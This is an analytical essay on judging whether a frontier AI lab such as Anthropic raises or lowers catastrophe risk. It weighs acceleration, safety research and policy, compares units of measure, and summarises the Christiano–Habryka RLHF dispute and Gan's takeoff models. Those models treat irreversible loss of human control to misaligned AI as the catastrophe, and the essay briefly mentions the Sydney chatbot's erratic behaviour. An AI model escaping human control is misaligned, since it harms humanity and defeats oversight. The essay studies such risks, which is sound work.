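# How views on alignment difficulty and timelines decide the verdict on a frontier AI lab

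## What it means to assess an AI lab channel by channel

Channel-by-channel assessment is a method for judging whether an AI company makes a catastrophe more or less likely. An assessor lists the channels, or separate ways the company affects the risk, estimates the size of each effect, converts the effects into one unit and adds them. The method is usually applied to frontier AI labs. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2023), a career guide from the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defines these as companies leading the development and deployment of the most powerful AI models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best known.

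Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, draws more of this scrutiny than its rivals because of what its founders say it is for. Former OpenAI researchers started the company in 2021. When it filed to go public in October 2026, the founders told prospective shareholders that they had set it up largely "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). In the same filing, the company warned that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic hopes to reduce the dangers of AI by building it, which raises the question of whether the world is safer with the company than it would be without it.

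### Alignment, catastrophe and timelines

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI acceleration from a safety perspective* describes it as aligning the goals of artificial systems with the broader goals of humanity. The worry is about systems more capable than the people who check them. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares those people to chess novices, who can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves even though a grandmaster easily spots theirs.

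Alignment difficulty is the amount of new understanding people need before they can make very capable AI act as intended, and nobody knows how great it is. Anthropic allowed for anything from very easy to impossible. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, was about as uncertain in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. For AI of roughly human level, he found it plausible that the problem is trivial or nonexistent, and also plausible that it is "fiendishly hard".

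Catastrophe here means human extinction, or a loss of control over the future from which humanity never recovers. Misaligned AI is one possible cause. Anthropic has described another, in which rapid AI progress disrupts employment, economies and the balance of power within and between nations. That disruption could be disastrous in itself or make it harder to develop AI carefully. An assessor has to decide first whether to count both dangers, since a lab might reduce one and increase the other.

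A timeline is the time left until transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In 2023 Anthropic thought effects on this scale might begin "in the coming decade". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now has a shorter timeline. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he puts "a country of geniuses in a data center" a few years away. Others expect transformative AI to take decades.

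### From a list of effects to a verdict

A channel is one way a lab changes the risk of catastrophe. The channels that come up in almost every assessment are acceleration, safety research and policy influence.

Acceleration is the number of months by which the lab's existence brings transformative AI forward. The standard example is a model release that spurs rivals. *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, considers whether Anthropic's Claude 3 model pushed OpenAI to hurry. Its author thought an earlier OpenAI release was unlikely, and found it more plausible that OpenAI would invest less in alignment than it would have with a larger lead. A count of months leaves out that second effect, which can raise the risk without changing when transformative AI arrives. The post also credits Anthropic's place at the frontier with a good influence on OpenAI's alignment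 research and safety commitments. One release can therefore have effects in several channels, some good and some bad.

One example in safety research is constitutional AI, a published Anthropic method that trains a model against written principles and needs less human feedback. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview from July 2025, Karnofsky counted it among several alignment methods that have spread across the industry. He added that some people take the methods' popularity as a sign that they make AI more commercially useful, not safer. If those people are even partly right, constitutional AI belongs under acceleration as well as research. Under research, Anthropic should get credit only for the difference it made. If another lab would have published something similar a year later, that difference is a one-year head start.

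Policy influence covers what a lab does to laws and regulations, such as backing a bill, asking for amendments or lobbying against it. An assessor might express it as a change in the chance that a given law passes. This influence can be good or bad, and a lab that helps to kill a useful law does harm. Assessors can also disagree about which laws are useful. In June 2026 Amodei argued that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so laws written in advance ran a high risk of being ineffective. A reader who accepts this will give little weight to how Anthropic affected the bills of those years, while one who thinks an imperfect early law would have been very valuable will give it a lot.

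Karnofsky's *Playbook* also includes the money a successful lab can spend on alignment, the security and governance practices other labs can copy, and the staff who take their experience to other companies or government. An assessment can treat these as separate channels or as parts of the main three, and the total will be the same as long as it counts each effect only once.

A lab usually cannot avoid the harmful channel. Anthropic holds that good safety research needs frontier models, because some dangers may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. It also concedes that research done for safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. On this view, a lab cannot do the research without risking the acceleration, so it is more useful to assess their combined effect.

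For each channel, the assessor makes a channel estimate, which is the size of the lab's effect compared with a world without the lab, in whatever unit suits that channel. That world still contains the other labs. Without Anthropic, many of its researchers would be working at them, and its investors would have put their money elsewhere. Karnofsky relied heavily on this point in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president. He said that if Anthropic quit, AI progress would slow somewhat because fewer people would be working on it, but rivals would be delighted and would find recruiting easier. If everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies altogether, he expected "a slight slowing down", but thought the world would be worse off on balance.

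Karnofsky was describing a departure in 2025. A world in which nobody founded Anthropic in 2021 is a different and more speculative comparison, because four years of rivals' decisions might also have gone differently. The acceleration estimate could be much larger in one case than in the other, so two assessors who haven't agreed on which case to use may think they disagree about facts when they are making different comparisons.

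Estimates in months, research output and chances of legislation do not add up as they stand. Each needs a weight, the factor that turns it into the common unit. The unit here is percentage points of probability of catastrophe, though months of timeline or money would also serve. The verdict is the weighted sum:

verdict = (acceleration × its weight) + (research × its weight) + (policy × its weight)

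or, for any number of channels,

V = e₁w₁ + e₂w₂ + … + eₙwₙ

where each e is a channel estimate and each w is its weight. A positive V means that the lab raises the risk of catastrophe, and a negative V means that it lowers it. The weight on acceleration is normally positive, since most assessors think that lost time adds risk. The weights on useful research and good policy are negative.

### Disagreeing about estimates and disagreeing about weights

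The formula separates two disputes that people often conflate. The first is about an estimate, namely whether Anthropic brought transformative AI forward by a week or by a year. People who agree on that, and on everything else Anthropic has done, can still disagree about the weight, which is how much worse off the world is for each month lost.

Both disputes appear in *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, a 2023 post arguing that people worried about AI should not stay out of the field for fear of speeding it up. The post leaves readers to judge how much staying out would slow AI down, then asks, "is that time worth the cost?" The author answers no, expecting a minor delay and large losses: less alignment research, less caution inside the leading labs, and a weaker case for government action once the field's prominent researchers no longer include people who take the risk seriously. A reply below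 the post accepts that cautious builders are better than careless ones and probably necessary for survival. But experts strongly disagree about whether caution would be enough, as the reply notes, and better data on how fast the labs are moving would not resolve that disagreement.

Defenders of a lab can also make two arguments that sound alike: that the lab hardly speeds up AI, or that it does but the lost time matters little. Karnofsky's *Playbook* makes the first argument, that a lab can keep its effect on the pace of AI small by never releasing anything more advanced than its competitors already have. This claim can be checked, and later evidence casts some doubt on it. In July 2025, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that many people thought Anthropic had the best models in the world. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's share filing as saying that it will not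 slow the frontier on its own and that its core business plan is to have AI help build its own successors. This evidence doesn't establish how many months Anthropic has sped AI up by, but it makes a very small estimate harder to defend. It doesn't affect the argument that the lost time matters little.

Two assessors can agree on what a lab has done and still reach opposite verdicts because they weight its effects differently. In an example with invented numbers, both agree that a lab has brought transformative AI forward by three months and has produced 300 researcher-years of alignment work that nobody else would have done. Both ignore policy. Assessor A thinks each lost month adds 0.1 percentage points of risk and each 100 researcher-years removes 0.2. Assessor B thinks the figures are 0.4 and 0.1.

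- A: (3 × 0.1) − (3 × 0.2) = −0.3 points, so the lab lowers the risk.
- B: (3 × 0.4) − (3 × 0.1) = +0.9 points, so the lab raises it.

With the research held fixed, A's verdict turns from approval to condemnation at six months of acceleration, and B's at about three weeks. Both would approve of the lab if it had sped AI up by a week and condemn it if it had sped AI up by a year. Their different weights lead to opposite verdicts only if the acceleration is between about three weeks and six months, so it is worth checking whether the plausible estimates fall in such a range before arguing about how hard alignment is.

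### Worldviews and the usual rule

Real assessors mostly derive their weights from beliefs about AI in general, whereas A and B might have picked theirs at random. Here, "worldview" means a pair of these beliefs, about how hard alignment is and how soon transformative AI will arrive. The same actions by the same lab can be very valuable under one worldview and do net harm under another.

Anthropic reasoned about itself this way, at least for difficulty. It wrote that if alignment turns out to be easy, its actions have much lower stakes, and it might turn to helping policymakers with the political and economic dangers that remain. In the intermediate case, it would mainly contribute by finding and spreading safe ways to train powerful systems. If the problem is close to unsolvable, it would gather evidence that safety techniques fail and warn the world's institutions so that they can prevent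 the development of dangerous AI. The company did not put numbers on any of these roles or on the acceleration that comes with them.

As a rule of thumb, research and policy dominate the verdict if alignment is easy or timelines are long, and acceleration dominates if alignment is hard. We can say that a channel dominates when its term in the formula, estimate times weight, is larger in absolute size than the other terms together. This definition makes the rule testable. It would fail if, for example, someone with a pessimistic view of alignment and reasonable estimates found that the policy term was larger than the acceleration term.

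The rule also has a gap, because someone who expects alignment to be hard and transformative AI to be decades away gets both answers from it.

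## Choosing a common unit: probability of catastrophe, months of timeline, or money

To test the usual rule, an assessor first has to express acceleration, research and policy in one unit. People have tried probability of catastrophe, months of timeline and money. Each requires conversions that depend on beliefs about alignment and timelines, so those beliefs affect the result.

| Unit | Exact meaning | Measured directly | Needs conversion |
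|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage point | A change of 0.01 in the probability that a catastrophe ever happens | The outcome, but no channel | Every channel |
| Month | A shift of one month in the date when transformative AI arrives anywhere in the world | Acceleration | Research and policy |
| Dollar | Either what a reduction in risk is worth or what it costs to buy | Spending, such as a safety budget | Acceleration, policy and the results of research |

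### Probability of catastrophe

A percentage point is too coarse for measuring what one person or grant achieves, so some people count in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe. A percentage point equals 10,000 microdooms, and a basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) equals 100. The changes are absolute, so a fall in risk from 20% to 10% and a fall from 70% to 60% both count as 100,000 microdooms.

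A simple model from 2023 used microdooms to value a career in AI safety. It assumed that 350 people worked in the field and that expanding the workforce to an ideal size of 100,000 would lower existential risk by 20 percentage points. It also assumed logarithmic returns, so each doubling of the workforce removed about the same amount of risk. On these assumptions, one additional career averted 49 microdooms.

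That figure looks wrong at first. Spreading 20 points logarithmically between 350 people and 100,000 gives the next person

0.20 × ln(351/350) ÷ ln(100,000/350) ≈ 0.000101,

or 101 microdooms, about twice the published result. The difference comes from the starting point. The model's 20 points cover the whole range from zero people to 100,000, so the existing 350 have already achieved part of the reduction. Adding 1 to the number of people, because zero has no logarithm, gives the total reduction from n people as

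R(n) = 0.20 × ln(1 + n) ÷ ln(1 + 100,000).

R(351) − R(350) is then 0.0000494, which rounds to the published 49 microdooms. On this reading, the first 350 people removed 10.2 percentage points of risk, and the next 99,650 would remove only 9.8.

The first 350 people averted about 290 microdooms each, six times as many as the next recruit would. An assessor who credits a lab's safety team at this average rate will therefore get a far higher total than one who counts only what the team added to an existing field. The marginal rate also falls as more people join. Adding 300 people to the 350 would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1.07 percentage points, compared with 1.47 if each averted 49 microdooms, as the first new recruit would. If the field had already grown tenfold, one more career would avert about 5 microdooms.

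Other assumptions about returns give other answers. If growth from 350 people to 10,000 removed 10 points linearly, each career would avert about 10 microdooms. A third version assumed that the existing 350 people had together removed 10 points, with a tenth of them responsible for 90% of the impact. That gave a mean of 286 microdooms per person but a median of only 31. All three versions assumed that existential risk from AI was above 20%, and the modeller called them extremely naive. They give a sense of scale, but they differ enough to show how little anyone knows about the research weight.

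The figure of 49 microdooms per career is low enough to change assessor A's verdict in the earlier invented example. A estimated that each of the lab's 300 researcher-years removed 20 microdooms, and assessor B estimated 10. If a career lasts ten years, 49 microdooms per career is about 5 per researcher-year, so the lab's research would remove only 0.15 percentage points of risk. A estimated that the three lost months added 0.3 points, so A would have to condemn the lab, as B already does.

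Microdooms are attractive because people can use them without agreeing on how much the future is worth. Someone who expects 10^20 future people and someone who expects 10^40 would value a safety grant very differently if they counted lives, but they can still agree that it averts 30 microdooms.

They also have to agree on how long the danger will last, because a microdoom is a change in total risk, not in the risk for a given year. Suppose two people both put the total risk at 20%, and both think a programme will cut the risk in the next ten years by a tenth. One thinks the danger will be over in ten years, so the programme removes 2 percentage points, or 20,000 microdooms. The other thinks the 20% is spread over a thousand years, so only about 0.2 points fall in the next ten, and the programme averts around 200 microdooms. Their counts differ by a factor of a hundred even though they agree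 about what the programme does while it runs. Two assessors of a lab can disagree in the same way if one thinks the danger ends when transformative AI arrives and the other thinks it begins then.

### Months of timeline

Months are the natural unit for acceleration, but they must measure how much sooner or later transformative AI arrives worldwide. A lab that postpones its own model by a month usually delays that arrival by much less, because its competitors carry on. Longterm Wiki's *AI Acceleration Tradeoff Model*, which language models largely wrote, estimates that one lab's voluntary slowdown delays transformative AI by 5–15% of the slowdown's length. That figure is a guess, but if it is right, a ten-month pause by one lab would delay transformative AI by two to six weeks.

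Measuring research and policy in months means finding the delay that would reduce risk by the same amount. Longterm Wiki proposes this as a common unit for safety work. In its example, a year of extra preparation reduces risk by 1 to 4 percentage points, so a research programme that reduces risk by 2 points is equivalent to a delay of six months to two years. This fourfold range comes entirely from the estimate of how much risk a month of delay removes, and any conversion of research into months depends on that estimate.

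Research can also be valued without using probabilities. A month's delay gives everyone in the field another month to work. If p people do research at the average rate, a delay of m months produces m × p researcher-months, so spending n months to achieve it is a better use of a researcher's time than ordinary research if m × p is greater than n. In a field of 1,000 people, losing three months removes 250 researcher-years, so a lab that caused the loss and contributed 300 researcher-years would have added slightly more research than it removed. In a field of 2,000, the loss would be 500 researcher-years, well above the lab's contribution.

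This calculation treats all research time as equally valuable. In 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez used a similar argument to urge more alignment researchers to work on buying time, but they thought some months were worth much more than others. Late in the timeline, there would be more researchers, a better understanding of the problem and nearly finished systems to study. With AI assistants, a year of alignment research at that point might be 5 to 10 times as valuable as a year in 2022. They also thought it plausible that the best researchers were more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, so most of a delay's value would come from the extra time it gave a few people.

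If they were right, a single number of months can't describe a lab's acceleration. Slowing capabilities research in general spreads the extra time over many years, while a pause just before deployment, after a test reveals misaligned behaviour, adds all of it at the end. Larsen and colleagues also assumed that alignment was hard and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, would probably arrive within 5 to 15 years. Months seem a better unit to people who share those assumptions, because they already think the world is short of time.

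### How Christiano and Habryka got from dollars to weeks

Even acceleration, which months measure directly, is hard to estimate. Putting a figure on it in weeks takes a lot of judgement, as a dispute about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows. RLHF trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, at first under Dario Amodei. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT, and some people in AI safety came to think the research had done more to speed up AI than to make it safe.

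Christiano (2023) defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He made what he called a wild guess that his part in RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He argued that others would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially, and that cruder methods worked nearly as well in the meantime.

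Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. He said ChatGPT had an impact because the public had not noticed how good language models already were, and that people would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT. Christiano suggested asking how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

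Habryka based his number on total AI investment in 2023, which he estimated at $200–500 billion, including what large technology companies spend internally. He guessed that this total could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that half of the variation depended on which products succeeded. Product success could therefore account for $50–125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8–20% of that, which he thought reasonable for the biggest AI product in years.

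That settled much of the argument, because Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment. He was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to a total of $200–500 billion, an increase of 2–5%. Another commenter thought $50 billion was a more realistic total for the major companies, which would make $10 billion a fifth of their spending.

Christiano then converted the share of investment into time, guessing that a 2–5% increase could bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He gave no formula, but he listed the growth rate of investment among the things that mattered. If investment doubles every year, a permanent increase of 2–5% would make it reach each level about one and a half to four weeks early. Investment is only one input to progress, so one or two weeks is plausible. Overall, he thought that withholding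 ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go towards AGI more directly than most AI investment does, so he multiplied its effect by 3 to 5. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka added the rest because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and because he expected the new money to attract more. He said he was very uncertain about the multiplier, and neither man had data that could settle it.

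Later evidence on RLHF was ambiguous. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in public in early 2023. Habryka took this as a sign of what happens without RLHF, assuming without confirmation that Microsoft had trained Sydney some other way. The reply was that Microsoft had trained it badly.

By the end, the two men's ranges were four weeks apart at the nearest point. Moving from dollars to weeks had turned what looked like a total disagreement into a fairly narrow one about a multiplier and a race, but it left open how bad a lost week is. Christiano thought that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did no great harm and might even be good, partly because so little work on reducing the risk was being done per week in 2018. At the invented rates from the earlier example, his upper figure of 4 weeks at B's 0.4 points a month comes to about 0.37 points,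 the same as Habryka's 16 weeks at A's 0.1, so the total alone would not show which of them had made the estimate.

Counting weeks also left out Habryka's biggest worry, that ChatGPT would bring more companies into the race. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the existing AGI labs and expected regulation to be harder with both committed to AI. Another commenter thought large firms might welcome rules that burdened their smaller competitors.

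Slowing AI now does not necessarily make it arrive later. Christiano argued that if developers avoid RLHF or hold back investment, progress speeds up afterwards, when people realise what the technology can do. He expected this to cancel most of the benefit of the delay. An assessor who counts months has to subtract the later speed-up from the initial delay, because a month gained in 2023 and lost in 2027 leaves the date of transformative AI unchanged.

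### Money

Money seems the easiest unit to add up, and some of a lab's effects are already in dollars, such as its spending on alignment research. But a dollar value for reducing existential risk can mean different things. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) describes three: the value of the lives saved, based on what people would pay for a longer life; the cost of saving the same number of lives through global health charities, at about $5,000 per life; and the lowest price at which a donor can buy the reduction.

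These meanings lead to very different numbers. In the essay, which he wrote several years before publishing, NunoSempere lists past answers to what a basis point of existential risk reduction is worth. One person offered $100 million to $1 billion, based on the grants available. Another offered $3.5 billion, based on the lives of people already alive. Open Philanthropy's estimate of $200 trillion for saving the world works out at $20 billion per basis point, and his own earlier answer was more than $70 billion. When he asked instead what donors should be eager to pay, he arrived at about $5.4 million. He divided the available money by the total risk, reasoning that it would be a good outcome if everyone trying to reduce existential risk spent all their money and brought the risk to zero.

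He uses headphones as an analogy. He once estimated that good headphones were worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him, but he could buy an excellent pair for less than $500. Paying $6,000 just because they were worth that much to him would have been a mistake, but so would concluding from the price that losing the ability to hear music would be only a $500 loss. An assessor who uses the price of cheap safety grants to value the harm a lab does makes the second mistake.

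*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million that US government agencies use as the value of a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. At that rate, reducing the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) is worth $1,000 per person, or roughly $340 billion for the US population. That is more than 60,000 times NunoSempere's $5.4 million, and the figure excludes future generations and everyone outside the country.

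How much to spend is a separate matter, since the money may not work. In Jones's model, the best share of income to spend on reducing the risk, s, satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is a multiple of annual consumption. With inputs he considers cautious, a country should spend 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of its income on the problem. His fuller baseline calculation gives 15.8%. But if the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the right amount can be zero, even though the lives at stake are worth just as much. The value of the risk is the relevant number for a verdict on a lab. The effectiveness of spending matters when estimating what the lab's safety budget achieved.

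Longterm Wiki also has a model that assesses Anthropic in dollars. Language models wrote most of it, the wiki's creator has warned that an uncited figure may be a guess by Claude, and nobody has maintained it since May 2026. Its inputs are therefore not evidence about the company, and it is useful only for showing how a dollar assessment like this can go wrong.

The ledger puts the harm at $0.5 billion if Anthropic brought transformative AI forward by 3 months, $2 billion for 12 months and $5 billion for 24. That is about $167 million a month in the first two cases and $208 million in the third. The optimistic and pessimistic scenarios therefore differ mainly in how much Anthropic accelerated AI, and only slightly in how much harm each month of acceleration does. No scenario fits the view that alignment is very hard and each month is precious, which would make the same acceleration much more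 harmful.

The other model on the wiki, the *AI Acceleration Tradeoff Model*, makes the value of a month depend heavily on how prepared the world is. It estimates that a year's delay removes 2 to 4 percentage points of risk if the world is very unprepared, and less than 0.1 if safety research and governance are nearly sufficient. Combined with the ledger's $2 billion a year, these figures imply that a basis point of risk is worth $5–10 million in the unprepared world and more than $200 million in the prepared one. But the same reduction in the chance of extinction should not be worth at least twenty times as much just because the world is better prepared. The inconsistency arises because the ledger assigns a fixed dollar value to each month. It should assign one to each point of risk instead, so that the value of a month changes with the worldview.

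The ledger also has a simpler fault. It labels its optimistic case clearly positive, but the entries add up to minus $50 million, a small net harm equal to about nine days of acceleration at the ledger's own price. A total this close to zero doesn't justify a confident label in either direction.

### Adding channels and averaging worldviews

An assessor needs a common unit to add up a lab's effects across channels, and then to average the totals across worldviews for anyone unsure which one is true. The effects can be added only if one unit of harm in any channel cancels one unit of benefit in any other, and the totals can be averaged only if the unit is worth the same in every worldview.

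Percentage points pass the first test as long as the effects are small. If research and policy would each remove 2 points from a 20% risk on their own, together they would remove about 3.8, because each removes a tenth of whatever risk the other leaves. Adding the two effects gives 4, an error that is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. If each would halve the risk on its own, together they would remove 15 points, while adding gives 20, so an assessor who believes the effects are that large has to work out their joint effect.

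Verdicts on single labs can't simply be added to get the effect of the industry. If a company needed both of its two founders to exist, each founder is responsible for all of it when compared with a world without that founder, and their separate impacts sum to twice the company's. Christiano raised a related worry about ChatGPT, though a later comment pointed out that it was too strong. He thought that if every important product and decision got as much credit as Habryka was giving ChatGPT, the total would far exceed the variation in investment to be explained. But when causes are independent, their variances add up, not their effects. A hundred independent causes, each moving investment up or down by $10 billion, produce a typical swing of only $100 billion.

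Percentage points also pass the second test. Someone who considers A's and B's worldviews equally likely can average their verdicts of −0.3 and +0.9 points and conclude that the lab adds 0.3 points of risk. This works because averaging probabilities, weighted by how likely each worldview is, gives another probability.

Months fail this test because a month is worth four times as much to B as to A, and averaging the same two verdicts in months reverses the sign. Money passes only if the assessor sets one price for a percentage point of risk and uses it in every worldview, in which case the dollar figures just restate the points. Dollar figures can still be useful for comparing a lab with other things a donor might fund. For the verdict itself, it is simpler to estimate acceleration in months, convert it to percentage points separately under each worldview, and publish the conversion rates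 so that others can dispute them.

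## How much catastrophe risk a month of delay removes

To convert months into percentage points, an assessor must estimate how much the probability of catastrophe changes when the world gains or loses one month before transformative AI. In the invented example, assessor A put this change at 0.1 percentage points and assessor B at 0.4. A real estimate has to begin with what people would do with the extra month.

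The forum post *Slowing AI* lists several uses for the time before dangerous systems arrive. Researchers can work on alignment and strategy, governments can respond, and the field can recruit. Developers can also take on the extra burden of making a system safe, known as the alignment tax.

These uses have different requirements. Research needs capable people and models worth studying. A known safeguard needs only a developer willing to install it, so a month can remove risk even if nobody discovers anything. Institutions change in steps, so one more month usually doesn't affect whether a law is in force before a dangerous deployment. Occasionally it does, and the risk a month removes is an average over both kinds of case.

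If none of this advances, a month of delay only postpones the catastrophe. A company that would have released a misaligned system in June releases the same system in July. The probability that a catastrophe ever happens stays the same, or may rise because the systems already in use remain dangerous during that month.

### A model of safety research during takeoff

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the tradeoff between what people learn in a month and the danger of waiting. The paper covers one frontier lab during a takeoff period, which begins when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The lab divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable, and doing safety research.

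The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and the danger has two sources. State hazard comes from operating a system of a given capability, so it builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger system, so it depends on how far capability advances and not on how long that takes. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which shrinks both:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

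Raising S by 0.69 halves the hazard of every later system. The total hazard H is the sum of the monthly hazards, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. Gan counts hazard only until the end of takeoff, which assumes that an AI still under control then can help align its successors.

The main inputs come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario. In August 2026 it published proposals for pacing AI development, with a worked example that Gan turned into a model.

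| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Probability if the government caps each company's risk | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Use of computing power at full speed | 50% capability, 5% safety, 45% customers | Gan's assumption |
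| Effect of better models on capability research | Ten times as fast by the end of takeoff | Gan's assumption |
| Effect of more computing power on capability research | Four times the power doubles the speed | Gan's assumption |
| Safety learning that needs no dedicated computing power | Half | Gan's assumption |
| Hazard in the upper half of the capability range | Three quarters of the total | Gan's assumption |
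| Division between state and step hazard | Equal | Gan's assumption |
| Yield of safety research | 8.3% of later hazard removed per month | Fitted to the fall from 75% to 40% |

The yield in the last row matters most for the price of a month. A probability of 75% corresponds to H = 1.386, and 40% to H = 0.511. Gan treats the government cap as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which safety research continues at its usual rate, σ. The yield then has to satisfy

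0.018 + 1.386 × e^(−12σ) = 0.511,

where 0.018 is the danger of operating the initial system during the pause. The solution is σ = 0.0861, so one month removes 1 − e^(−0.0861), or 8.3%, of all later hazard.

The 8.3% is therefore a forecasting group's judgement about one policy, restated as a monthly rate. If the group had judged that the cap would cut the risk only to 60%, the same calculation would give about 3.6% a month. If it had judged that the cap would cut the risk to 25%, the result would be about 12.6%. As Gan acknowledges, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard.

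Gan's value for a month of pause is m × A − w. Here m is the knowledge people gain in the month, A is the hazard still ahead and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. Multiplying by e^(−H) converts the result into probability. At the start of takeoff, this gives

(0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024) × 0.25 ≈ 0.029,

or 2.9 percentage points. If the lab also moves its capability computing to safety research during the pause, it learns 2.16 times as fast, and the month is worth 6.4 points.

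A month of delay then removes less risk as takeoff proceeds. At full speed, the hazard rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20, which would mean a 70% chance of catastrophe within a month. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. From month 15.9, an ordinary pause does more harm than good, because the current system is already very dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

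Pausing for a year at the start and moving the capability computing to safety cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. But Gan mainly asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly hazard and a limit of 12 months on delay. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82, about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all computing power on safety, or 17.2 months in total. Takeoff can last at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the fitted yield, the halvings would take more than 30 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

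One policy works if productivity is at least 69% of the fitted value. The lab spends a year on safety alone, then repeats the full-speed path while putting all its spare computing power into safety. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the lab needs only an eighth of it for capability research. The remaining risk is 8% if productivity is 69% of the fitted value and 2% if it equals the fitted value. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. For productivity between 57% and 69% of the fitted value, Gan could neither find a policy that works nor rule one out.

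If safety research achieves nothing, most ways of slowing down increase the risk of catastrophe. Fixing the shares of computing power so that takeoff ends a year late raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, and making researchers use 21-month-old models raises it by 16.8. An early 12-month pause still lowers it by 4.7 points, because the lab resumes with more computing power and spends less time at each dangerous level. This assumes that rushing through the later levels adds no danger of its own.

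### The same model with competing labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) uses the same takeoff model for three labs racing each other. In it, a year of safety research multiplies later hazard by about 0.36, which is the same fitted yield compounded over 12 months. The two papers' agreement on this point is therefore not independent evidence.

In Gan's model, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them, but arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. The three labs and the catastrophe figures again come from the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that the prize is half of the industry's final value and that labs discount the future at 3% a year. He then set the advantage of arriving early so that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power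 on capability research. With that setting, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5.

This paper also gives a "value of a month" of 8.3%, which is easy to confuse with the yield. It is the absolute fall in H, 0.083, when every lab slows down enough to arrive a month later. The extra knowledge lowers H by 0.108, and the extra time exposed to dangerous systems raises it by 0.026. If the risk at full speed is 75%, the month lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.083 × 0.25, or 2.1 percentage points. If that risk is 25%, H falls by only 0.017 and the probability by about 1.3 points.

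If the labs race, they finish takeoff in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximises their joint payoff would extend takeoff to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6%. If the rule can delay the finish by at most a year, the risk is 47%. The first 12 months of delay remove 28 percentage points of risk, or 2.3 a month, and the next 39 months remove 41, or 1.1 a month.

A single lab can't bring about these months of delay alone. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce their capability research only from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. The risk is 53% with two labs, and a third raises it to 75%. Gan chose the inputs to make three labs race at exactly this speed, so this comparison illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure the effect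 of any company, including one that entered the race late.

### A simple formula for the price

Gan's results suggest a simpler formula that an assessor can use with any level of risk. It leaves out the danger of waiting and assumes that all the hazard still lies ahead. If a month of preparation removes a share s of the total hazard, H falls by sH. The probability 1 − e^(−H) changes by about e^(−H) for each unit of H, so

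price of a month ≈ s × H × e^(−H).

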